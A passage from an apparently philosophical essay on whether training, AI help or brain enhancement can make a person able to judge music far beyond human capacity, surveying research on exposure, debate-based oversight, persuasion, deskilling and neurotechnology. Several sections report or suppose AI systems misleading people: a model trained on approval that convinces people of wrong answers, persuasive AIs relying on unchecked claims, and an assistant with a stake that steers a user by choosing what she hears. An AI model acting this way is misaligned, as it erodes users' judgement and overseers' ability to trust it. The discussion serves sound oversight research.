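Cutting repeated the test with children aged six to nine, who chose the more often reproduced picture only 51% of the time. Because children have seen few Impressionist paintings, he infers that the adults' preference comes from exposure. But children should also show no preference if the more often reproduced pictures are better in ways that take years to appreciate.

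His last study is harder to explain away. During 21 lectures, he showed another class pictures from 51 of the pairs, without comment and for about two seconds each time. The less reproduced picture of each pair appeared four times and the other once. In the next lecture, 116 students compared the pairs. They chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, against 57% for the same pairs in the first study. The comparison is imperfect because these were different students two years later. Still, about eight seconds of looking at each less reproduced picture, spread over weeks, seems to have been enough to cancel the more reproduced pictures' advantage, and Mara's training would take thousands of hours.

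Cutting himself assumes that famous works deserve their fame, and thinks many neglected ones deserve it equally. Since all his pictures were by accomplished painters, his students may have begun to notice real merits in the lesser-known ones. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) saw a way to separate the two explanations. If repetition simply produces liking, people should like bad pictures more as they see more of them, but if it helps people see what is there, they should like them less.

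They used 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, a hugely popular American painter whom critics despise, as the bad pictures, and 12 landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as the good ones. More than a hundred students at the University of Leeds took part. One group saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group saw them only when rating them. On a ten-point scale, the control group's average liking for the Kinkades was 5.8, and the exposed group's was 4.92. For the Millais pictures, the control group's average was 5.22 and the exposed group's was 5.67, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A press release from the University of Leeds, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, nevertheless reported that students liked Millais more after exposure.

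*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, which doubts whether we can ever know why we like a work of art, gives several reasons to think the experiment settles little. Meskin and colleagues decided in advance that Kinkade was the bad painter, but the control group liked him better than Millais. They found no statistically significant difference between the effects of exposure on the two painters' ratings. Within the exposed group, students rated the pictures they had seen often lower than those they had seen once for both painters, though for Millais the drop could again be chance. Four in five of the pictures were Kinkades, so the students may simply have grown tired of him.

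Repetition can also lower liking without artistic judgement. In *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019) found that people liked unpleasant images less after repeated flashes too brief to notice. Meskin and colleagues argue that the Kinkades were not "negative" in the psychologists' sense. That seems fair, since students who had not seen them before rated them slightly above the middle of the scale.

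Meskin, Moore and colleagues offer their result as a rough test of quality in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), an article for a general audience. By this test, a picture is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. They had considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as a further source of bad pictures, but dropped them after coming to like his work. They reasoned that they would have come to like it less if it had been bad, which is consistent with their test. But a sceptic would say that exposure had made the four of them like bad art, and that they had discarded the evidence of this.

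Neither experiment tested training as Hume understood it. The students saw each picture for a few seconds, and no one taught them what to look for. The experiments still give Mara a reason to want a comparison. Without knowing which was which, she could spend equal time on the real piece and on a fake in which the AI had shuffled the voices so that they no longer answered one another. If she came to love both, familiarity would be the likely cause.

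### How reliable are the trained?

A trained judge should at least score the same wine consistently. Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed four years of results from a test of this. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines and, without being told, tasted three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About one judge in ten kept the three scores within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

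These are poor results for people whose job is to award medals, even though tasting thirty wines in a row is tiring and a judge may taste a wine accurately but still waver over its medal. They suggest that experts recognise faults more reliably than they rank excellence. The AI told Mara that the music is among the best things a life can contain, which is a claim about the top of the scale, where Hodgson's judges were least consistent.

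What people expect can also change what they experience. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* reports that tasters who smelled a white wine that researchers had dyed red described it almost entirely in words for red wine. In another study it describes, over 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. Researchers divided some of the visitors into eight separate groups, in which each person could see how often the others had downloaded each song. Different songs became the most popular in different groups. The best songs, as judged by visitors who could not see the counts, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Mara had been told that the music was wonderful before she listened to any of it. Hume asks a judge to be free from prejudice, and she can no longer meet that condition unless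 her trainers can test her on pieces the AI has told her nothing about.

### Who stays, and what they forget

Nearly all chess masters think chess is worthwhile, but people who find it tedious rarely become masters. This selection would make Mill's test favour almost any demanding pastime. Suppose 1,000 people start training to follow music in eight voices. Of these, 300 succeed, but only 100 of them come to love the music, and the other 900 people give up. Ten years later, the only experts are the 100 who love the music, and they all recommend it.

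The remedy is to follow everyone who started the training. The 700 who left before they could follow eight voices show that the training is hard, but they never heard what they were supposed to judge. The 200 who learned to hear the music and then left are much better witnesses. Including them lowers the share of competent listeners who love the music from all to one in three. That might still be a good reason for Mara to try it, but it is far below Mill's "all or almost all". Researchers can also study people who did not choose the training because they loved the subject, such as children in compulsory music lessons. Cutting's students were a little like this, since they came for lectures on perception and were shown the paintings as well.

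Selection can also happen within a single life. If Mara had found eight voices tedious, she would probably have stopped there, so she would reach twelve only if she was enthusiastic. Her enthusiasm at twelve voices is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone also considers what she would have said if she had been less enthusiastic.

Training may also weaken a person's feel for what they used to enjoy. After ten years of studying counterpoint, Mara might find ordinary songs thin. She would have known both pleasures, but Mill also requires a judge to be equally susceptible to both, and she no longer would be. Perhaps the songs are thin and she can now hear it, or perhaps she has lost the ability to hear what is good in them.

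One reply is that the loss is not inevitable. Plenty of musicians love both fugues and pop songs, and Mara could keep singing with her old friends while she trains. The change is also gradual. Justin White (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023) describes Samantha, who resolves to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong. She thinks of herself differently at once, but tense situations still seem to her to call for an apology. White holds that people trying to change often still see the world partly through the outlook they want to leave. Mara, too, might call herself a lover of counterpoint long before she hears it the way a lover of counterpoint does, so her early claims to love it deserve some suspicion. For a while, though, she would have both outlooks, which is probably the best time to ask her to compare them.

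Later, her trainers could ask her to predict which new songs untrained listeners will love, and to explain why. Her contempt for songs should count for little if she gets this badly wrong. If she gets it right, she still understands their appeal, even if she doesn't feel it. This kind of check works for comparing pieces of music, but it is much less clear that one person can understand two whole ways of life at once.

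### What training could do for Mara

Training would help Mara most with concepts, since she does not need it for facts that the AI can tell her. A teacher can show her how to recognise a theme that returns upside down or at half speed, and she can test herself against the score as she goes. The AI would have to invent a course for the forms that exist only in music for two hundred voices.

Training can sharpen a sense she already has, as when wine tasters learn to notice smells that most people miss, but it won't give her a new sense such as sonar. Feelings are probably similar. Practice may attach her emotions to new objects or blend them in new ways, but if the music requires an emotion that human brains cannot produce, she won't feel it however long she listens.

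It would be easy to change what Mara cares about. Rewards, admired teachers and repetition can all make a person care about something, even something worthless. If her love of the music grew along with her ability to hear it, and she remained unmoved by the shuffled fake, that would be some evidence that she had learned something about the music. We would still need further tests to tell whether the change was learning or the replacement of one set of values by another.

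Memory and attention limit what training can do. Practice lets people treat many small things as one larger thing, and composers have long relied on this. Thomas Tallis wrote his sixteenth-century motet *Spem in alium* for forty voices, arranged as eight choirs of five. A listener can follow the exchanges between choirs without following all forty lines. Mara could learn to hear two hundred voices as eight groups of twenty-five, which would leave her 28 relations between groups to follow. But if the beauty lies in the 19,900 pairs of single voices, this grouping would hide most of it.

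She could instead listen to the pairs one at a time. If the piece lasts five minutes, hearing every pair once would take about 1,660 hours, or about four and a half hours a day for a year. Hearing them all together would require far more attention than anyone is known to have gained through practice.

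## Does AI assistance make a person a better judge, or judge in their place?

An AI could follow the voices Mara cannot. As she listens, it might dim every line of the score except the two she should attend to, or tell her that the ninetieth voice has just answered the twelfth. She would notice things practice alone had not taught her to hear, and would probably feel surer of her opinion of the music.

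Help like this teaches Mara if she can still hear more in the music once the AI is off. If she can't, the AI has only supported her, as glasses help a short-sighted person only while they wear them. The AI could also replace her judgement by forming an opinion of the music that she repeats as her own. All three may feel the same to her.

Switching the AI off shows whether it has taught her, but not whether it has been supporting her judgment or replacing it, because in both of those cases she does well with the AI and badly without it. To tell them apart, her trainers could secretly put mistakes into the AI's comments. If she catches them, for example by objecting that the twelfth voice was silent, she is listening to the music with the AI's help. If she accepts the false comments as readily as the true ones, the AI has been replacing her judgment.

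### People who know less than the AI

AI researchers study similar questions because they want people to be able to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching to practise this with existing AIs. Researchers choose a task at which the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts then assess how well they did.

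Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. One group chatted with an AI about exam questions, many in specialised subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the AI scored 66% at best, and people using the AI scored 75%. For the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Each group had five people, but the averages leave out one person from each who had done better alone than the AI, so they cover only eight people.

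The AI supported these people but seems to have taught them little. They answered the hundred assisted questions first and saw the correct answer after each, but their scores still dropped when they then worked without the AI. The questions were so varied that there was perhaps little to learn from them. The participants did develop some sensible habits, such as asking for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story. They found the AI less helpful with questions open to interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because it tended to make things up. Mara's question about the music is more like these questions than like an exam question.

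An AI can also criticise an answer instead of supplying one. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they had missed. This works well when the reader can check the flaw, for example by finding the sentence the summary got wrong. When she cannot, another AI could criticise the critique. In a debate, two AIs keep criticising each other's arguments in front of a judge.

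Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, held debates about stories that the AIs could read and the judges could not. Each AI defended a different answer for three rounds. The AIs could quote the story, and a tool marked any quotation that matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. When they could question a single AI, which defended the wrong answer half the time, they chose the right answer 78% of the time.

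Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. They tested the effect on AI judges. Judges that read debates became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent, while judges that dealt with a single AI became less accurate.

### Has debate held up?

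It is easy to do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time, but people normally ask an AI for the answer it considers best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which more elaborate methods did not help people do better than asking a capable model for that answer. It also notes that no published test with human judges and an up-to-date model had shown such a method doing better than plain consultation.

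This is not very surprising, because if an AI is honest and nearly always right, people who agree with it will get more answers right than people who weigh its arguments and sometimes reject them. That is a good reason to let it check a tax return. But Mara has no record of the AI being right about music like this, so she cannot tell whether to agree with it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which debate helped people who started out wrong. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of a strong AI raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Among people who instead questioned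 a single AI with an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The judges who saw debates still ended up far below the 88% in Khan's experiment. One likely reason is that the debaters had no story to quote from, so the judges had no marked quotations to rely on.

Carro and colleagues came close to testing whether debate teaches judges. After the debate, they asked some judges about a different claim within the same topic, and 58.4% answered correctly. That was about the same as for judges who were asked about the claim they had just read about, but not reliably better than guessing. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

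The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Gemma, a small open model, much less accurate. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AIs imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% on disputed claims about COVID-19 after debates, while human judges scored 70.1%. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would still have a reason to consult Mara rather than an imitation of her, because the imitation would get its beliefs about music from a description of her, and nobody could describe how she would respond to two hundred voices.

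Debate may also help less as the AIs improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues tested supervision in four games. Debate did best when they held the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI fixed, but every method worked less often as the AI grew stronger. The gap between Mara and an AI that can follow two hundred voices is very large.

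### What remains when the help stops

Students have to sit tests without the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, this was a randomised trial in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some students practised on their own, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with one that gave hints but withheld the answers.

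KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone, so the hints helped them during practice without teaching them more. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

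But AI-written help can teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who worked through mathematics problems with ChatGPT's hints had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

The effect of AI assistance seems to depend largely on how much of the work people still do themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help, and varied what each request cost. People asked more often when requests cost less. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and those who worked more out for themselves improved more. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with, although Wu and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating each person's initial ability. Their results also suggest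 that judging people by their performance with the AI overestimates what they can do alone.

Randomised trials avoid that selection problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their mathematics and reading comprehension in the short term, but they then did worse without it and gave up more readily. A tendency to give up would matter a lot to Mara, who has thousands of hours of listening ahead of her.

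Experienced people may lose some of their ability too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics began using an AI in some examinations to mark possible growths on the screen. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the comparison was not randomised, and that the season or a change in the patients might explain the drop.

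A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. After allowing for differences between the patients, these doctors' later results were no better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' results barely changed throughout. A few of the less experienced doctors did little work in the last stage, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect.

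Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI with other patients, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may wear off. They also cite research showing that doctors' eyes move less when the AI is on. Mara may similarly stop searching for voices if the AI always lights up the right ones, and start searching again when it is gone. A test the day after she gives it up could therefore underestimate what she has learned, and a test a few weeks later would be fairer.

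She should also hear each passage before she reads the AI's comments on it. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that people and AIs work together less well when the AI answers before the person has tried the problem.

### Convinced without being informed

An AI can change Mara's mind without improving her ability to judge. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval could make it better at convincing people that its answers were right, without making the answers right more often. They had not asked the model to mislead anyone, but the training rewarded wrong answers that looked right because people approved of those too.

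*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs moved it by 4.6 points more.

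The AIs seem to have won by saying more. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. This comparison covers only 13 groups of conversations, so it cannot prove that accuracy makes no difference. It is still worrying that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and that their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

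The AI would not need to study Mara's weaknesses to do this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in large experiments, persuasion depended more on how much factual detail a message contained than on whether it was tailored to the listener, though studies disagree about the effect of tailoring. An AI could tell her forty things about the music in fifteen minutes, and she might feel that she understood it much better.

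Her confidence would be a better guide to whether she was right if she had heard both sides. In Carro's experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, well above the average. Khan and colleagues also found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after talking to a single AI.

Waiting would also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Mara waited that long before approving an implant, an effect of this kind would mostly have worn off, unless she had kept talking to the same AI.

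### Questions without an answer key

Researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether help made the judges more accurate. They could check exam answers against a key, claims about a story against its text, and a diagnosis of a growth against laboratory results. They have no such check for a claim about a new good. If Mara changes her mind about the music after a debate, nobody can score the change as an improvement or a mistake.

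It is reasonable to hope that a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them, to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Suppose one AI tells Mara that the ninetieth voice answers the twelfth, and the other denies it. The score will settle this, much as a marked quotation did for Khan's judges. But if the second AI agrees that the voices answer each other and calls the effect mechanical and dull, the score will not help her. Debate could therefore correct many of her mistakes about what is in the music, and some bad judgements of value rest on such mistakes. It would help her much less with any disagreement about value that remained once those mistakes were corrected.

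Without an answer key, Mara can still test whether she is consistent. Carro and colleagues mention earlier evidence that, when debaters take turns, judges may favour the one who speaks second. If Mara's opinion of the music changes when the AIs swap places, the order has influenced her. If her opinion stays the same, it could still be wrong.

### An AI that asks questions

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an artificial moral adviser. The user supplies her own moral standards, and the AI advises her based on them, using more information and applying them more consistently than she could. She can reject the advice. They modelled the adviser on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows all the relevant facts and has no bias, but it starts from the user's values.

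Mara might tell such an adviser that she likes warmth, surprise and tunes she can remember. It could then report how much of each the music contains. But if the music is good in some way she cannot yet imagine, that quality will not be on her list. The adviser would very accurately apply the standards of someone who cannot yet hear what is good in the music, and might tell her not to bother with it.

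Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) objected that people who only receive advice do little thinking of their own. They proposed instead a Socratic assistant that asks a person what evidence she has, what she means by her terms and whether her reasons support her conclusion. It can also point out her limitations, but she draws the conclusion herself. The school trial gives this idea modest support. Withholding the answers prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, though it did not make the students better at mathematics than practice alone.

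Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) doubted that a neutral questioner is the best teacher, since people also learn from others who hold definite views and defend them. They suggested using several AIs that represent different traditions of wisdom. Giubilini and other colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a person's own past writing and decisions, so that it could show her what she has tended to value. That might help Mara remember, after years of counterpoint, why she used to love songs. It would be less useful for judging something unlike anything in her past.

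Questions can also steer a person's judgment. "Did you notice how the low voices answer each other?" and "Were you bored by the fourth minute?" are both fair, but an AI that asked only the first kind could bring Mara to a favourable verdict without stating one. A person who cannot defend her love of a simple tune against clever questioning is not necessarily wrong to love it.

In a famous example of Socratic teaching from Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square and, by asking questions, leads a boy who has never studied geometry to work out how to draw another with twice its area. The boy can do this because he can see the whole drawing. Questions would not help Mara in the same way, because she cannot hear the whole piece and being asked about it will not give her that ability.

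### When the assistant made the claim

Mara's assistant may be the same AI that told her about the music. Its maker might sell the implants, or its training might have rewarded it when people agreed with it. Either would give it a stake in her verdict. The closest case in the experiments is Khan's single AI, which had an answer to defend. Its judges did worse as it became more persuasive.

The danger is smallest if the AI teaches Mara to follow sixteen voices unaided. It could choose its exercises from the loveliest passages, but once she has learned, she can listen to passages it did not choose. She should then be able to hear when one voice replies clumsily to another, as well as when it replies beautifully.

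If the AI only supports her, it keeps control of what she hears. Suppose it highlights a hundred of the 19,900 pairs of voices, and every one is delightful. It has shown her nothing false, but it chose which pairs she heard, and they are only about half of one per cent of the total. To prevent this, someone else could choose the pairs at random. She could also test the AI on music in four voices, which she can follow without it, just as people can test a telescope by reading a distant sign through it and then walking up to check.

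If the AI replaces her judgement, its stake in the outcome directly influences her verdict. Her report that the music is wonderful would then be no better evidence than the claim she set out to check. The AI's stake can also influence her earlier, when she approves a step. If the AI helps her decide what kind of listener to become next, it could recommend the kind most likely to agree with it. A second assistant with no connection to the first would make this harder.

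An honest AI would remove these dangers, but it would not increase how much she can attend to. It could highlight all 19,900 pairs at once, and she would still follow only a few of them.

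## What can drugs, brain implants and genetic selection do for a judge?

Neither practice nor an assistant gives Mara enough attention for two hundred voices, so she might consider changing her brain directly. Current methods make at most a modest difference to healthy people, and some can also change what a person wants or believes.

### Smart drugs

Students and office workers already take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and the wakefulness drug modafinil to try to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined trials in healthy people who were not short of sleep. It found that methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The gains were larger for recall (0.43) and sustained attention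 (0.42). Modafinil improved memory updating, which means replacing old information in the mind with new, by 0.28 standard deviations.

The gain in attention is less certain than the gain in memory. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention.

These figures come mostly from short laboratory tasks, and the drugs may do less for harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults a puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items a knapsack could carry. Twelve items make 4,096 possible sets, so a person needs a good method. At each of four sessions, held at least a week apart, participants took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo without knowing which.

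People were about as likely to find the best solution on the drugs as on the placebo, but on average they packed slightly less value. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine made them work longer and move more items in and out. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. On all three drugs, each move added less value, apparently because they chose items more haphazardly. Those who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

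The trial tested only single doses in a small group, but the reversal should worry anyone who wants to pick a good listener and make her better. On methylphenidate, Mara might listen to the score for hours, jumping from voice to voice, and take her persistence as a sign that she was making progress.

A stimulant could also affect how much Mara cares. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (2025) describes research in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. If Mara gets bored before she can hear what is good in the music, the drug might help. But it could make dull music interesting too, so she would also have to listen to the fake with the shuffled voices while on the drug.

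### Currents and implants

Electrodes on the scalp can pass a weak current through part of the brain while a person learns. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn a numerical task but made what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies, Shrey Grover and colleagues found that a related method, which uses alternating current, brought modest to moderate improvements in cognition. Stimulation might therefore help Mara learn new concepts sooner or hold a little more in memory. But if it made her listening less automatic, she might understand each relation between voices and still be too slow to hear it as the music went by.

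Implants could in principle do far more, such as supply a new sense, extend memory, produce a feeling or change what a person cares about. But the main successes in human trials have been in restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech people could no longer understand. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into words with about 97% accuracy. Mara needs to take in more information, whereas this implant carries information out of the brain.

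Cochlear implants carry information into the brain and let many deaf people follow speech, though music often sounds poor through them. The nearest thing to a memory implant is a system that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018 on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded the patterns of activity that went with successful memorising and played them back as stimulation. The patients' memory for what they had seen improved by roughly a third. This is different from being able to attend to more things at once, and nobody knows whether a healthy brain would benefit as much.

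### Choosing an embryo

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and pick the one with the best genetic score for some trait. If the scores of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, choosing the best of *n* embryos gives an expected gain of

G = Eₙ × s

where Eₙ is how far the highest of *n* random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, E₁₀ is about 1.54. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) took *s* to be 7.5 IQ points, assuming much better genetic prediction than existed then, and so arrived at a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise it only to about 19, because Eₙ grows slowly. With the predictors available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5 points. Predictors may have improved since, but that estimate is a better guide to what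 parents could actually have obtained than the earlier one.

Genetic selection could give someone more memory or make it easier for her to learn concepts. It would not give her sonar, since it only chooses among the genes her parents already have.

The larger problem is that genetic selection does nothing for Mara. It benefits a child who does not yet exist, who cannot approve the step and may not grow up to care about music. If Mara's daughter learned to follow six voices, she could tell Mara what she heard, but Mara would hear no more than before.

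### How far away are two hundred voices?

Nobody has measured how many more voices these methods would let a person follow, but a crude estimate is possible. Suppose people can follow four voices on average, with a standard deviation of one, and that gains on tests carry over in full. Methylphenidate's effect on recall would then add less than half a voice. The 2.5 IQ points would add a sixth of a voice (IQ has a standard deviation of 15), and Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points would add about three-quarters. A person with every advantage described so far might follow five or six voices.

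Two hundred voices would be 196 standard deviations above the average. Different assumptions could change that number a great deal and still leave the music out of reach. Current methods adjust how well an ordinary human brain works, but Mara would need something closer to a new kind of brain. No published result gives reason to expect one soon.

### The man who was asked with the current off

Deep brain stimulation sends a current through electrodes implanted deep in the brain, mostly to treat movement disorders. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman who had received it for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, he was in hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help.

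When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood returned to normal and he understood his situation again, but he could no longer leave his bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) write in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the range of settings that let him move without making him manic had narrowed as the disease advanced, until none was left. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

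The doctors judged the patient competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was off, but not when it was on and made him manic. So they asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on. He was then legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward, as he wished.

It made sense to ask the man they did, since he could understand and weigh both options. His reasons for choosing as he did are less clear. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated, but he may just have hated being bedridden. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls Kraemer's suggestion speculative, because it rests on her reading of the case and not on anything the patient said.

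He may have chosen the current so that he could move rather than to judge better. He reasonably accepted a future self whom his doctors would not trust to make decisions. Mara could likewise approve an implant because it would make life more fun or less painful, but that would be the wrong kind of approval for her purposes.

Her case also differs from his in when the patient is fit to be asked. The Dutchman could presumably remember being manic and compare the two lives when his head was clear. Mara might be competent to choose a treatment with her implant off but unable to hear what she was being asked about, and once it was on she might hear everything but be too elated to judge it soberly.

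### Asking twice

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking patients with a brain stimulator for their decision twice, once with the device on and once with it off. They imagine Ruth, who has bowel cancer and is legally competent in both states. With the device on, her mood is low and she prefers the simpler operation, which would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face the harder operation that might remove it. If a patient gives the same answer both times, her doctors need not worry about the device. If her answers differ, they could follow the one she gives in her usual state, or her earliest or latest answer. They could also redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states, or write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.

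Exchanging reasons looks the most promising for Mara, but it would work badly in one direction. With the implant on, she could read that she used to find the piece a muddle and remember why, but with it off, she might read that the ninetieth voice makes sense of everything the twelfth has done and have no idea what she had meant. Meier and D’Sa point out a deeper difficulty, which Ruth faces too. If a person's answers with the device on and off still differ after she has considered both sets of reasons, she has no neutral state in which to settle the matter, because the device is always either on or off.

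Switching the implant off doesn't fully restore the earlier person either. The effects of the current can take hours to fade, the electrodes leave scars, and some changes might become permanent after long use. The patient also remembers what happened while it was on. Still, a change that Mara could mostly undo would be far safer than one she could not, and asking her in both states would at least show that her answer depended on the implant.

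The Dutch case is extreme. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), which covers 32 people with Parkinson's disease, 17 of them with deep brain stimulation, patients and relatives reported that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic, though the two groups partly disagreed about the changes. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), based on interviews with six patients and five caregivers, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with the people they had been before they fell ill. All of these people were already ill, so it is hard to say which changes came from the stimulation and which from the disease or its relief. None of them became able to grasp something that healthy people cannot. These cases give Mara good reason to expect that an implant might alter her character,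 but little idea of how a much larger enhancement would alter it.

### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

A drug can leave a person with different beliefs even if their brain returns to normal within a day. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who were planning to take a drug such as psilocybin or ayahuasca at a ceremony. They asked, for instance, whether the mind is just a product of the brain, and whether everything in the universe has some kind of consciousness. 866 people answered, but only about 122 are included in the before-and-after comparison.

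Those people had moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, and most of the convinced materialists changed their position. The effect size of the shift was 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. For people who had never taken a psychedelic before, it was 0.53 and then 0.73.

A survey like this cannot separate the drug's effects from those of the ceremony or the participants' hopes for it. Timmermann and colleagues therefore added similar questions to a randomised trial of treatments for depression. The 30 patients who received psilocybin shifted away from physicalism (0.45), while the 29 who received a standard antidepressant did not shift noticeably. The evidence that the two groups differed was fairly weak. According to a 2024 commentary, *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and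 research*, a later longitudinal study by Nayak and colleagues found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs.

If the effect is real, other people seem to contribute to it. Beliefs shifted more in participants who had felt emotionally in tune with the group during the ceremony, particularly if they tended to conform to their peers. Timmermann and colleagues did not measure what the other participants or the trial staff believed, so they cannot rule out that participants adopted some of their new beliefs from the people around them.

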